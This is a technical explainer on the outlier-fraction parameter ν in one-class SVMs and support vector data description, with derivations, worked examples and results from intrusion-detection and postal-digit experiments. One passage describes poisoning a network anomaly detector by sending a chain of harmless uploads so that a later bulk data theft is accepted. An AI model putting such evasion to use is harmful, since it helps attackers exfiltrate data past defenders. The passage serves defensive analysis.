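# The outlier-fraction parameter in one-class SVMs and support vector data description

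## One-class detectors and training data that is not clean

A one-class detector learns a boundary around one kind of data, usually the normal kind, and flags whatever falls outside it. An ordinary classifier needs examples of every class it must distinguish. TU Delft's *One-class Classification*, an introductory web page, gives the example of a classifier that separates apples from pears. It can only label objects as one or the other, so it labels an object that is neither as a pear. A one-class detector would reject that object as an outlier. Engineers use such detectors to monitor machines for faults, medical researchers use them where healthy people far outnumber patients, and security teams use them to look for break-ins on computer networks.

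The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) and support vector data description (SVDD) are two well-known, related detectors of this sort. The one-class SVM separates the training data from the origin of an abstract "feature space" with a hyperplane (a flat surface) and flags points on the origin's side. SVDD encloses most of the training data in a small sphere in such a space and flags points outside it. Each has a parameter that lets some training points stay outside the boundary, ν (nu) in the one-class SVM and its counterpart C in SVDD. Users have long hoped that this parameter would let them train on data that already contain anomalies.

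### Why "normal" data contain attacks

Labelled anomalies are scarce and, in network security, hard to obtain. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026) note in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* that labelled attack traffic is costly to collect and often does not exist for new malware. A team can stage attacks and record them, but Eskin, Arnold and colleagues object in *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework* (2013), a patent on work they had published in 2002, that a detector built this way covers only the attacks somebody thought to stage. Normal data seem easy to collect from any running system. This is much of the appeal of the one-class SVM, which Amer, Goldstein and Abdennadher describe in *Enhancing One-class Support Vector Machines for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* as needing only normal data for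 training.

A recorder on a live network records everything, including any attacks. Kamiguchi and Nishio consider traffic from home and office gateways, where some devices may already be infected when recording starts. They cite a Nokia report of a 2 percent monthly infection rate in residential networks. In industrial plants, attack records often get into an archive marked "normal" through clerical errors. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list three problems that can cause this: missing labels, attack periods whose logged start and end times do not match the data, and careless merging of exported files.

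Removing the attacks from the log by hand is also impractical. Eskin and colleagues mention one network operations centre whose packet headers filled 23 gigabytes in 72 hours. Laskov, Schäfer and Kotenko (2004), in *Intrusion detection in unlabeled data with quarter-sphere Support Vector Machines*, call such checking tedious at best and infeasible for large samples. They warn that if contaminated data are treated as clean, the detector will accept later intrusions that resemble the ones in the training set.

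The contaminated share, p, is the true fraction of training points that are anomalies, whether they got there by accident or were planted deliberately. The user seldom knows p. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) call it practically impossible to estimate accurately in changing, untrusted environments. Published figures need some care because researchers calculate them differently. When Ozbek and colleagues inject attacks at "10 percent", they mean 10 percent of the clean pool, so p is about 9.1 percent of the final training set.

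### Feature vectors, kernels and two kinds of error

A detector takes each record as a feature vector, a fixed list of numerical measurements. For a network connection, these might be its duration, the number of bytes transferred and the number of failed logins. Their scales differ so much that a byte count in the thousands would outweigh a login count of two or three. Eskin and colleagues therefore convert each numerical feature to the number of standard deviations from its mean over the training data.

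The detector then needs a measure of how alike two records are. A kernel is a function that takes two feature vectors and returns such a measure. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, which *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) defines as

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two vectors and σ is the kernel's width. Identical records score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they move apart. How fast it falls depends on σ. Two records three units apart score about 0.01 when σ = 1 and about 0.61 when σ = 3. A narrow kernel makes each training point an island and gives a ragged boundary; a wide one gives a smooth boundary that may run across empty space. Some software asks for γ instead of σ, as does *Malicious Overtones* (2019), which applies a one-class SVM to the detection of data theft. With the kernel written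 as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), γ equals 1/(2σ²), so a large γ means a narrow kernel.

*Kernel methods in machine learning* explains that a kernel's similarity score for two records is also the dot product of their images in a feature space. The geometry of both detectors depends on this dot product. A hyperplane or sphere in the feature space can correspond to a very irregular boundary around the original data, and the software never has to compute the images because it can calculate the distances between them from the kernel alone. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two images is 2 − 2k(x, x′), so no two images are ever more than √2 apart. A record ten units from all normal traffic is therefore almost as far from it in feature space as a record a thousand units away. With this kernel, an extreme measurement cannot shift the boundary in proportion to its size, as it would shift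 an average.

A detector can err by flagging a normal record (a false alarm) or accepting an anomaly (a missed anomaly). The false-alarm rate is the fraction of normal records it flags, and the detection rate is the fraction of anomalies it flags. Overall accuracy is not very informative when anomalies are rare. Eskin and colleagues point out that where normal records outnumber intrusions by 100 to 1, a detector that flags nothing is right about 99 percent of the time.

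### Scattered outliers, clusters and poison

Suppose an office network has logged 1,000 connections, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are not, so p is 2 percent. The two features of each connection are the volume of data sent and the number of connections to the same machine in the preceding two seconds. Both are measured in standard deviations of the ordinary traffic, and nearly all of that traffic lies within three units of its mean. The kernel width σ is 1. The 20 unwanted records could have entered the log in quite different ways.

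They could be unrelated, scattered outliers, such as a misconfigured printer, a single port scan and a lone password-guessing attempt. Suppose each lies at least five units from every other record in the log. Its similarity to any other record is then below 0.000004, so it is isolated in feature space.

Intrusion records in the training data could form a cluster. Suppose a tool on one infected machine makes the same connection 20 times, producing 20 records that lie within a tenth of a unit of each other and far from ordinary traffic. Their similarity to normal records is close to zero, but their similarity to one another is above 0.99. Eskin and colleagues recognised that this is a problem for methods that judge a record by its distance to other records. The same intrusion often occurs many times in network data, so each copy has close neighbours and may not look anomalous.

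The records could also be poison, which is training data that somebody added or altered on purpose so that the trained detector makes the errors they want. Here the attacker plans to send out a large batch of stolen files, which would produce a record eight units above the mean on the volume axis. That record is the target point, the malicious input the attacker wants the retrained detector to accept. The attacker first sends 20 harmless uploads with volumes of 3, 3.25, 3.5 and so on up to 7.75 units above the mean. Each has a similarity of about 0.97 to the next, and they form a chain from the edge of normal traffic to one step short of the target.

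Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe the conditions that make this practical. Network behaviour changes, so operators retrain their detectors regularly, and new data usually enter the training set without verification. The attacker does not need permission to alter stored records, only the ability to send new ones, which anyone who can reach the network has. (How far the boundary then moves depends on the retraining rule and on how much of the traffic the attacker supplies.)

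The contaminated share, p, is 2 percent in all three versions of the log, so a user who knew p exactly still could not tell which version they had.

### Relying on attacks being rare and different

Early work on unsupervised intrusion detection, meaning detection from unlabelled and possibly contaminated records, relied on assumptions about the data. Eskin and colleagues explicitly assume that normal records vastly outnumber anomalies and that anomalies are qualitatively different from normal records. Under those conditions, attacks fall in sparse regions of the feature space, where an algorithm can detect them. For one of their methods, they specify that more than 98 percent of the training data should be normal.

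They also describe two cases where this fails. In a SYN flood, which swamps a server with connection requests, the attack records may be as numerous as the normal ones and occupy a region just as dense. An authorised user who misuses the network in ways that look legitimate produces records that lie among the normal ones. The flood is clustered contamination on a large scale. The misuse records are rare but not different, so they fail the other condition, and a poisoner tries to cause the same failure.

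Their main test used the KDD Cup 1999 data, about 4.9 million connection records with 41 features each, from a simulated military network under 24 types of attack. As supplied, the data were nothing like what the method required: Laskov and colleagues put the anomalous share at about 75 percent. Eskin and colleagues filtered out attacks until 1 to 1.5 percent remained. The justification was realism, since the data set's makers had packed it with attacks for the benefit of methods that learn from labels. It does mean that the rarity assumption held because the experimenters had arranged it, and that they knew p when they set ν to 0.01. Their kernel setting was σ² = 12. (Laskov and colleagues report it as σ = 12, a much wider kernel, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.)

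They then varied the alarm threshold and recorded how many attacks the one-class SVM found at each false-alarm rate. The last two columns below convert their rates into counts for 10,000 connections, of which 1 percent are attacks.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 990 | 98 |
| 6% | 91% | 594 | 91 |
| 4% | 67% | 396 | 67 |
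| 3% | 5% | 297 | 5 |

About ten in eleven alarms in the top row are false. An operator who tightens the threshold to save analysts' time loses nearly all detections as the false-alarm rate falls from 4 to 3 percent. In the same test, a simple clustering method found 66 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The one-class SVM therefore did well only when it also raised many false alarms, even with contamination held near 1 percent and ν set to match.

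A smaller experiment in the same patent suggests the opposite. It used traces of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. For one program, ν was 0.05 even though 6 of the 13 traces came from attacks. At some threshold, the detector still caught at least one trace from every attack without a false alarm. Eskin and colleagues suggest that the features, counts of short call sequences, kept attack traces apart from normal ones. Thirteen traces are very few, but the result hints that a detector can sometimes find attacks that are not rare if they differ enough from normal activity.

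### What ν seemed to offer

ν appealed to these users because it seemed to let them specify the contaminated share of the training data. Eskin and colleagues write that it "corresponds to the ratio of expected anomalies in the data set". On that reading, the owner of the office log sets ν to 0.02, and the detector draws its boundary around the 980 good records and leaves out the 20 bad ones. *Malicious Overtones* instead describes ν as an upper bound on the percentage of *normal* points that the detector misclassifies. In that paper, the training data are clean and ν is a tolerance for false alarms. Both readings are possible because ν formally limits how many training points lie outside the boundary, whether they are normal or anomalous.

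Laskov and colleagues expected that setting ν to the share of attacks in the data would tune the detector to that share. To test this, they varied the share in KDD data from 1 to 20 percent and set ν to the exact value each time, which no real user would know. Accuracy fell noticeably as the share rose, and it fell about as much when they kept ν at 0.05. They attribute the drop to the rescaling of features, because more attacks shift the mean towards the attacks and make them harder to separate from normal data. That may well be right, but the experiment does not rule out the simpler explanation that attacks in larger numbers form dense regions of their own.

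More recent evidence is more favourable to the one-class SVM. Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven detectors on records from a water-treatment testbed, adding attack records equal to 1 to 10 percent of the clean pool. They scored the detectors by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if a detector finds most attacks and most of its alarms are real. The one-class SVM, with ν fixed at 0.01, started at 0.81 and never fell by more than 0.07. Three detectors that compare each record with its nearest neighbours started higher but fell by more than 0.64 in their worst conditions. The one-class SVM therefore appears robust to contamination up to nine times the value of ν.

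However, after each training run, Ozbek and colleagues replaced the boundary that ν sets with an alarm threshold chosen on a separate set of clean, labelled records that included attacks. Eskin and colleagues also varied the threshold and used labels to score the results. Both experiments show that a one-class SVM can still rank attacks as stranger than normal traffic after training on contaminated data. Someone with only the contaminated log has no labels for choosing a threshold and has to rely on the boundary that ν sets.

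## Writing the optimisation problem and reading what ν limits

*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, by Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, introduced the one-class SVM in 1999. They wanted to find a region that a new point, drawn from the same source as the training data, would fall outside with a probability ν that the user chooses beforehand. Removing bad records from the training data was not their stated aim. If 2 percent of what the source produces is attacks, those attacks are part of the distribution that the region is supposed to describe.

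Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001) gave a fuller account in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. Weinstein (2009) reproduces its main derivations and results in the seminar slides *Support Vector Novelty Detection*.

### The one-class SVM

Training a one-class SVM on n points x₁, …, xₙ means solving this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

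Φ(xᵢ) is the image of training point i in the feature space, and w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane. The score of a record x is the dot product w·Φ(x). The detector accepts x if its score is at least the threshold ρ, and flags it otherwise. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which the score of training point i falls short of ρ. The software solves for w, ρ and all the slacks together.

The hyperplane lies at a distance ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. Subtracting ρ in the objective favours a high threshold, which pushes the hyperplane away from the origin and towards the data. The term ½‖w‖² prevents the optimiser from increasing ρ without limit just by making w longer. The remaining term adds 1/(νn) to the objective for each unit of slack.

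The slack penalty determines how many points can end up outside. With w fixed, raising ρ by a small amount δ subtracts δ from the objective, but it also gives every point already outside δ more slack, which adds δ/(νn) per point. If m points are outside, the net change is δ(m/(νn) − 1), which is negative as long as m is less than νn. In the office log of 1,000 connections with ν = 0.02, raising ρ therefore lowers the objective until 20 records are on or below the threshold. For a given w, the best ρ is a percentile of the training scores.

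### The dual problem and its weights

With a Gaussian kernel, w has infinitely many components, so software solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown per training point. To derive it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint on a score and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivatives with respect to w, ξᵢ and ρ to zero gives three conditions:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ),  αᵢ = 1/(νn) − βᵢ,  Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

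Since βᵢ cannot be negative, αᵢ cannot exceed 1/(νn). Substituting the conditions back leaves the dual:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νn) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

αᵢ is the dual weight of training point i. ν now appears only in the cap on each weight. The score of a record x becomes Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), the weighted average of its similarity to the training points. The dual makes the weighted similarity among the training points as small as possible, so it favours points that are unlike the rest, usually those at the edge of the data.

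To see what the cap does, suppose 999 of the 1,000 records are practically identical and the remaining one resembles none of them. If the odd record has weight α, the double sum in the dual is α² + (1 − α)², which is smallest at α = ½. Without a cap, the odd record would therefore have half the total weight, score ½ like every ordinary record, and lie on the boundary with them. With ν = 0.02, the cap is 1/(0.02 × 1,000) = 0.05, so the odd record gets a weight of 0.05 and scores 0.05. The ordinary records share the remaining weight of 0.95 and each score 0.95, so the threshold is 0.95 and the odd record is far outside the boundary.

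At the optimum, two further conditions tie each point's weight to its position:

αᵢ (w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) = 0 and βᵢ ξᵢ = 0.

If αᵢ = 0, then βᵢ equals 1/(νn), which is positive, so ξᵢ must be zero. The point is therefore inside the boundary or on it. Deleting it from the training set would leave the detector unchanged.

If αᵢ is above zero but below the cap, βᵢ is still positive, so the slack is still zero. The bracket in the first condition must also be zero, so the score is exactly ρ and the point lies on the boundary. Software uses these points to find the threshold, because ρ = Σⱼ αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) for each of them. As Weinstein notes in the slides, nobody has to guess or tune the threshold separately.

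If αᵢ = 1/(νn), βᵢ is zero and the slack may be positive, so the point can be outside, though occasionally it lies exactly on the boundary. Every point strictly outside has positive slack, so its βᵢ is zero and its weight is at the cap of 1/(νn). The next step uses this fact.

### Counting points against the cap

At most a fraction ν of the training points can be strictly outside the boundary, a result Schölkopf and colleagues call the ν-property. Suppose m of the n training points are strictly outside. Each has weight 1/(νn), so their weights add up to m/(νn). All the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, so m/(νn) ≤ 1, and therefore m ≤ νn.

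Now suppose s points are support vectors, meaning that their weight is above zero. Their weights sum to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn), so s/(νn) ≥ 1, and therefore s ≥ νn. At least a share ν of the training points must be support vectors. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) puts both halves on one line:

(points outside)/n ≤ ν ≤ (support vectors)/n.

In the office log with ν = 0.02, at most 20 records can be outside the boundary. The number reaches 20 only if 20 records with a weight of 0.05 each use up all the weight, leaving none for points on the boundary. Normally a few boundary points carry weight, so 19 or fewer records are outside. In the simplified log, one record was outside.

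The proof uses only the constraints of the dual. It makes no assumption about where the data came from, so the ceiling holds for clean data, contaminated data and data that an attacker has written. For the same reason, it cannot tell an attack from a normal record. Eskin and colleagues took ν to be the ratio of expected anomalies, but the proof supports something weaker: if a user sets ν to the true contaminated share, the detector has *room* to exclude every anomaly. It may leave out normal records instead, or leave out very little. (How to choose ν when nobody knows the contaminated share is a separate problem.)

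The counting argument also transfers easily. *Towards Convexity in Anomaly Detection* (2024) proves a ν-property for a newer detector that can also learn from labelled anomalies, and obtains the same two bounds when there are none.

### When both shares approach ν

The upper and lower bounds differ by the share of points that have nonzero weight and lie exactly on the boundary. If that share shrinks to zero as the training set grows, both the share of points outside and the share of support vectors converge to ν. Schölkopf and colleagues show in the 1999 paper that this happens with probability 1 if the training points are independent draws from a single distribution with no discrete components, which means that no exact value occurs with positive probability. The kernel must also be analytic (in effect, infinitely smooth) and not constant, and ρ must not be zero.

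The Gaussian kernel meets the requirements on the kernel. It also ensures that ρ is positive, because ρ is a weighted average of similarity values that are all positive. Network data are more likely to violate the requirements on the data. Consecutive connections from one machine are not independent, and an attacker who chooses each new record after watching the detector's response makes the dependence worse. Automatic traffic also repeats itself exactly. If a log of 1,000 connections contains 30 identical status messages, all 30 have the same score, so either all of them fall outside or none do. If at most 20 records may fall outside, none of the 30 can, and the fraction outside may stay below ν however much similar data the operator collects.

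The two bounds hold for every training set regardless of this, but it matters to anyone who uses ν to predict how many records the detector will leave out.

### SVDD and the rule for C

Tax and Duin (1999) described the spherical detector in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*. Written in the feature space, as in their better-known article of 2004, its training problem is:

minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

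subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here a is the centre of the sphere and R its radius. Slack is now the amount by which a point's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and C is the penalty per unit of it. The same steps as before give a = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(xᵢ), so the centre is a weighted average of the training images, and they lead to this dual:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

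subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

A new record z is inside the sphere if its squared distance from the centre is at most R². In terms of the kernel, that squared distance is k(z, z) − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ k(z, xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The rule for C follows from the same count. Every point strictly outside the sphere has weight C, and all the weights sum to 1, so at most 1/C points can be outside. A user who wants that limit to be νn points sets 1/C = νn, or

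C = 1/(νn).

*On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) gives the relation the other way round, as ν = 1/(nC), and notes that the bounds also hold for SVDD. Later users of SVDD often build the rule into the method. *Peak Criterion for Choosing Gaussian Kernel Bandwidth in Support Vector Data Description* (2016) sets C to 1/(nf) and calls f the "expected outlier fraction", which treats an upper bound as an expected value, as Eskin and colleagues did.

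C is easier to misuse than ν because its meaning depends on the size of the training set. A value of 0.05 allows up to 20 points outside the boundary whatever the size of the set, which corresponds to ν = 0.02 when n is 1,000 and ν = 0.002 when n is 10,000. An operator who retrains on a growing log and leaves C unchanged therefore gradually lowers ν. Tax and Duin write that in practice the size of C "is not very crucial for finding a good solution". That is hard to accept for contaminated data, because on the office log, changing C from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the number of records allowed outside from 20 to 200.

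They also suggest a way to estimate the false-alarm rate without test data, based on leaving out one training point and retraining. If the point was not a support vector, the sphere stays the same and still contains it. If it was, the sphere can shrink and the point may fall outside. The share of support vectors is therefore an estimate of how often the detector will reject new normal records, assuming that the new records come from the same source as the old ones and that the old ones are normal.

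### Why the sphere and the hyperplane agree

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1 for every record, so the first sum in the SVDD dual is Σᵢ αᵢ, which is always 1. Maximising the dual therefore means minimising the double sum, as in the one-class SVM. With C = 1/(νn), the constraints also match, so the two duals have the same solution and SVDD's centre a equals the one-class SVM's w.

The decisions match too. Write s(x) for the score Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x). The squared distance from x to the centre is 1 − 2s(x) + ‖a‖², and this is at most R² exactly when

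s(x) ≥ (1 + ‖a‖² − R²)/2.

The right-hand side is the one-class SVM's threshold ρ. A record far from the centre of the sphere has a low score, and both detectors have the same decision boundary.

Because k(x, x) = 1, every image is at distance 1 from the origin. In three dimensions, all the data therefore lie on the surface of a ball, clustered in one patch. A plane through the ball cuts off a cap that contains the patch. A second, smaller ball placed over the patch can meet the surface in the same circle and enclose the same cap. In the 2001 article, Schölkopf and colleagues use this picture to explain why finding the smallest sphere amounts to finding the smallest cap.

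The agreement between the two detectors depends on k(x, x) being constant, which is true of any kernel that depends only on the difference between two records. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) proves the agreement under the equivalent condition that all training samples lie on a sphere of radius 1. With a polynomial kernel, k(x, x) grows with the size of the measurements, and Tax and Duin found that SVDD then adapts completely to the most remote objects, which is undesirable when the data are contaminated. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) is constant, so results about ν in the one-class SVM also apply to C in SVDD.

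### Very small and very large values

As ν approaches 0, the cap on each weight rises without limit, and the detector's boundary becomes hard, meaning it has to contain every training point. The boundary is already hard once the cap exceeds 1, because the weights sum to 1 and a higher cap has no effect. On the office log, this happens for every ν below 0.001. Chang, Lee and Lin prove a corresponding result for SVDD in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, showing that for any C above 1, the problem is identical to finding the smallest sphere around all the data.

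The boundary can also be hard at much larger values of ν. Suppose the hard-boundary solution for 1,000 records gives no record a weight above 0.01. For any ν up to 0.1, the cap is at least 0.01 and changes nothing. Each of these values produces the same detector, with no training record outside the boundary, even though ν = 0.1 allows up to 10 percent outside.

At the other end, ν = 1 sets the cap at 1/n, so the weights can sum to 1 only if each equals 1/n. The score of a record is then its average similarity to the whole training set, a Parzen window estimate of the density, and SVDD's centre is the mean of the training images. (Kloft and Laskov analyse the security of centroid detectors, which measure a record's distance from a centre of this kind.) For ν between the extremes, the score is still a kind of density estimate, but built only from the support vectors.

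The threshold stops being useful at ν = 1. Once all n points are on or below it, raising ρ by δ lowers the objective by δ through the −ρ term and raises it by n × δ/n = δ through the slack penalty. The objective stays the same, so ρ can rise past every training point. Schölkopf and colleagues met this problem when they compared ν = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 on artificial two-dimensional data. For ν = 1, they replaced the threshold that the algorithm returned with one set by hand that left a tenth of the points outside. Even so, the learned function, which at ν = 1 is the kernel average over all points, did not follow the shape of the data very well.

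SVDD has a further difficulty when C is below 1/n, which corresponds to a ν above 1. Each of the n dual weights must then be less than 1/n, so they cannot sum to 1 and the dual has no solution. Tax and Duin concluded that no solution exists and that C should lie between 1/n and 1. Chang and colleagues show that the original problem still has one. Reducing R² by δ lowers the objective by δ, while the added slack, at most δ for each of the n points, raises it by at most nCδ. When nC is below 1, reducing R² therefore always lowers the objective. The optimal sphere has radius zero and its centre at the mean, so the detector flags every record that does not coincide with the mean.

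Chang and colleagues report that users of their own SVDD software ran into the missing dual solution. The mistake is easy to make when the size of the training set changes. With 10,000 records, C = 0.0005 corresponds to ν = 0.2, but with 1,000 records the same C corresponds to ν = 2, and the detector is useless.

Chang and colleagues also repair the derivation of the dual. The problem as Tax and Duin wrote it is not convex in R, so a local minimum may not be the global one. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives R(1 − Σᵢ αᵢ) = 0, from which Tax and Duin concluded that the weights αᵢ sum to 1. This does not follow when R = 0. Chang and colleagues make the problem convex by replacing R² with a nonnegative variable. They then prove that the familiar dual is correct for C above 1/n, so users can trust the standard software in that range.

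Even inside the safe range, the sphere's radius may not be unique, although its centre always is, and this affects how ν can be read. Chang and colleagues give an example with four points on a line, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and C = ½, which corresponds to ν = 0.5. The centre is 0. With R² = 1, the two outer points are outside with a slack of 3 each, and the objective is 1 + ½(3 + 3) = 4. With R² = 4, no point is outside and the objective is again 4, as it is for every value in between. The same data and the same ν can therefore give a detector that leaves out half the training points or one that leaves out none. This can happen whenever every weight is either zero or at the cap, so that no point fixes the boundary. LIBSVM, a widely used software library, takes the middle of the range by convention, here R² = 2.5, which leaves the two outer points outside.

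### How closely ν matched the results on postal digits

Schölkopf and colleagues tested these predictions on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, each 16 by 16 pixels. The last 2,007 images form the test set. In one experiment in the 2001 article, they trained a one-class SVM on the zeros in the training set, then applied it to the zeros and the other nine digits in the test set. The results, which Weinstein reproduces, were as follows.

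| ν | Support vectors | Training zeros outside | Test zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 44% | 0% |
| 5% | 6% | 4% | 91% | 7% |

The ν-property holds in both rows, and the share outside is close to ν in each. Lowering ν from 50 to 5 percent moved the boundary outwards, so the detector accepted far more genuine zeros but also began to accept other digits. The tolerance for training points outside the boundary therefore also controls how tight the boundary is, and raising ν to make room for anomalies increases false alarms.

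The false-alarm rate was higher than ν in both rows, at 56 percent of test zeros for ν = 50 percent and 9 percent for ν = 5 percent. The share of support vectors, which Tax and Duin use to estimate this rate, was also too low. The test set may be part of the reason. According to the 1999 paper, researchers who had worked with the collection generally believed that some of its test images were hard or impossible to classify because they were mislabelled or the digits were badly cut out. But the ν-property allows such rates on any test set, because it limits only the share of *training* points that fall outside the boundary.

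Schölkopf and colleagues prove a separate bound for new points, but it covers only a region somewhat larger than the one the detector estimates, and Weinstein judges it too loose to apply directly. Based on their analysis, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to a fraction of ρ when the detector will be used on new data. If the training set is contaminated, a lower threshold would also admit more of the anomalies that ν was supposed to keep out.

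Their other digit experiment is closer to the problem of an unclean log. They trained the detector on the 2,007 test images, all ten digits together, to see whether it would pick out the bad ones. To each image they added ten numbers that encoded its label, because a well-drawn 3 labelled as a 5 looks normal unless the label is included. They used a Gaussian kernel with σ = 8 and set ν to 5 percent. Most of the 20 lowest-scoring images were atypical or mislabelled. They did not report how many mislabelled images stayed inside the boundary, so the experiment gives no detection rate.

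They also tabulated the results for the same images at different values of ν. The selected rows show how far the outcome can be from the chosen ν.

| ν | Training images outside | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% |
| 20% | 16.9% | 22.6% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 90.1% |

At ν = 5 percent, up to 100 images could fall outside the boundary, but only about 28 did. Each of these had the maximum weight, 1/(0.05 × 2,007), or almost exactly 0.01, so together they carried about 0.28 of the total. The remaining 0.72 was spread over roughly 185 images on the boundary, at an average of 0.004 each. It takes many images to mark out the edge of ten kinds of digit in 266 dimensions, and the weight on them is unavailable to images outside. At ν = 1 and 2 percent, nothing or next to nothing was outside, so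 the detector effectively had a hard boundary. Schölkopf and colleagues attribute the slack in the bounds to the sample, which was too small for the shares to have settled at ν. The gap narrows as ν rises, but someone with 1 or 2 percent contamination would choose the small values.

The kernel width can also change how many points the detector excludes for the same ν. On two artificial two-dimensional datasets with ν = 0.5, the detector left 43 and 47 percent of the points outside. In a further run with the same ν and a narrower kernel, it left out 38 percent, and the share of support vectors rose to 65 percent.

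After training, the user can find the actual figures by counting the training records that score below ρ (leaving out those within rounding error of it) and the records with non-zero weight. If far fewer than νn records score below ρ, as with the digits at 5 percent, the detector has accepted records that the user may have assumed it would exclude.

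## Setting ν when the contaminated share is unknown

Counting the training records outside the boundary shows the effect of a given ν, but the user has to choose ν first. The choice is awkward because ν both allows for anomalies and roughly determines how much normal data the detector will reject. *Data Depth as a Risk* (2025) advises setting ν above the expected fraction of outliers. By contrast, *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a chapter in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, describes ν as the probability that a new but regular observation falls outside the boundary.

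Suppose a log of 1,000 records contains 30 anomalies, so p is 3 percent, and the detector places the full fraction ν of records outside its boundary. In the best case, the records outside include normal ones only if every anomaly is also outside. In the worst case, they include anomalies only if every normal record is also outside.

| ν | Records outside | Best case: normal records rejected | Best case: anomalies accepted | Worst case: normal records rejected | Worst case: anomalies accepted |
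|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 3% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

Suppose a training log has 1,000 records, of which 30 are anomalies. At ν = 10 percent, the detector rejects at least 70 of the 970 normal records, or 7.2 percent. If new traffic resembles the log, a network with 10,000 normal connections a day will produce about 720 false alarms a day, even if the detector ranked every training record correctly. At ν = 1 percent, it accepts at least 20 of the 30 anomalies. Only ν = 3 percent could reject every anomaly and accept every normal record, but the user does not know that 3 percent of the log is anomalous.

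### How kernel width changes the effect of ν

Knowing p would not be enough either, because the kernel width also affects which records end up outside the boundary. Suppose the 30 anomalies have practically no similarity to any other record, and the kernel divides the normal records into g groups, with practically identical records within each group and no similarity between groups.

Without a cap, the dual problem spreads the weight equally over the 30 anomalies and the g islands, so each gets 1/(30 + g). An isolated anomaly's score is its own weight, and a normal record's score is the total weight of its island. Every record therefore has the same score and lies on the boundary, and the detector accepts them all. Only the cap of 1/(νn) can push the anomalies outside, and it has no effect unless it is lower than 1/(30 + g). The detector therefore excludes them only if

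νn > 30 + g.

With a kernel wide enough to make all normal records look alike, g is 1 and ν has to exceed 3.1 percent. Setting ν to the true share, 3 percent, excludes none of the anomalies. With 50 islands, ν has to exceed 8 percent. If the kernel is so narrow that every normal record is its own island, g is 970 and νn would have to exceed 1,000, which no permitted ν can satisfy. Real data do not divide into islands this neatly, but with a narrower kernel, describing the normal records generally takes more weight and leaves less for excluding anomalies.

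Changing the kernel width can also have much the same effect on error rates as changing ν. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, trained SVDD on 400 small patches of one image texture, then tested it on that texture and a second one. With ν = 0.2 and a width of 5.2 (their width s equals √2 times σ), the detector rejected 15.6 percent of the first texture and accepted 2.2 percent of the second. With ν = 0 and a width of 2.2, the figures were 15.2 and 1.8 percent. The error rates are almost the same, but the second detector had to enclose every training patch, including any near the edge of the region that contained some of the wrong texture. A user who adjusts the settings until the false-alarm rate looks right may therefore have made no allowance for contamination.

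### What a small sample can support

Tax and Duin estimate the false-alarm rate as the share of training records that are support vectors. This share is an upper bound on the share of training records that the detector would reject if each were left out of training in turn. The estimate worked well for a detector trained on 400 handwritten threes. Of these, 11 percent were support vectors, and the detector rejected 24 of 200 new threes, or 12 percent.

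The estimate cannot be below ν, because at least a share ν of the training points are support vectors. It also has a minimum that depends on the data, since the boundary needs a certain number of support vectors however small ν is. If it needs ten, the estimate is at least 20 percent with 50 training records and 1 percent with 1,000. With 50 records, the limit on outliers is half a record at ν = 0.01 and one and a half at ν = 0.03, so fine distinctions between small values of ν mean little.

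Contamination distorts the estimate further. Every anomaly outside the boundary is a support vector, so the estimate counts it as an error even though the user wanted the detector to exclude it.

### Guessing the share or fixing a false-alarm rate

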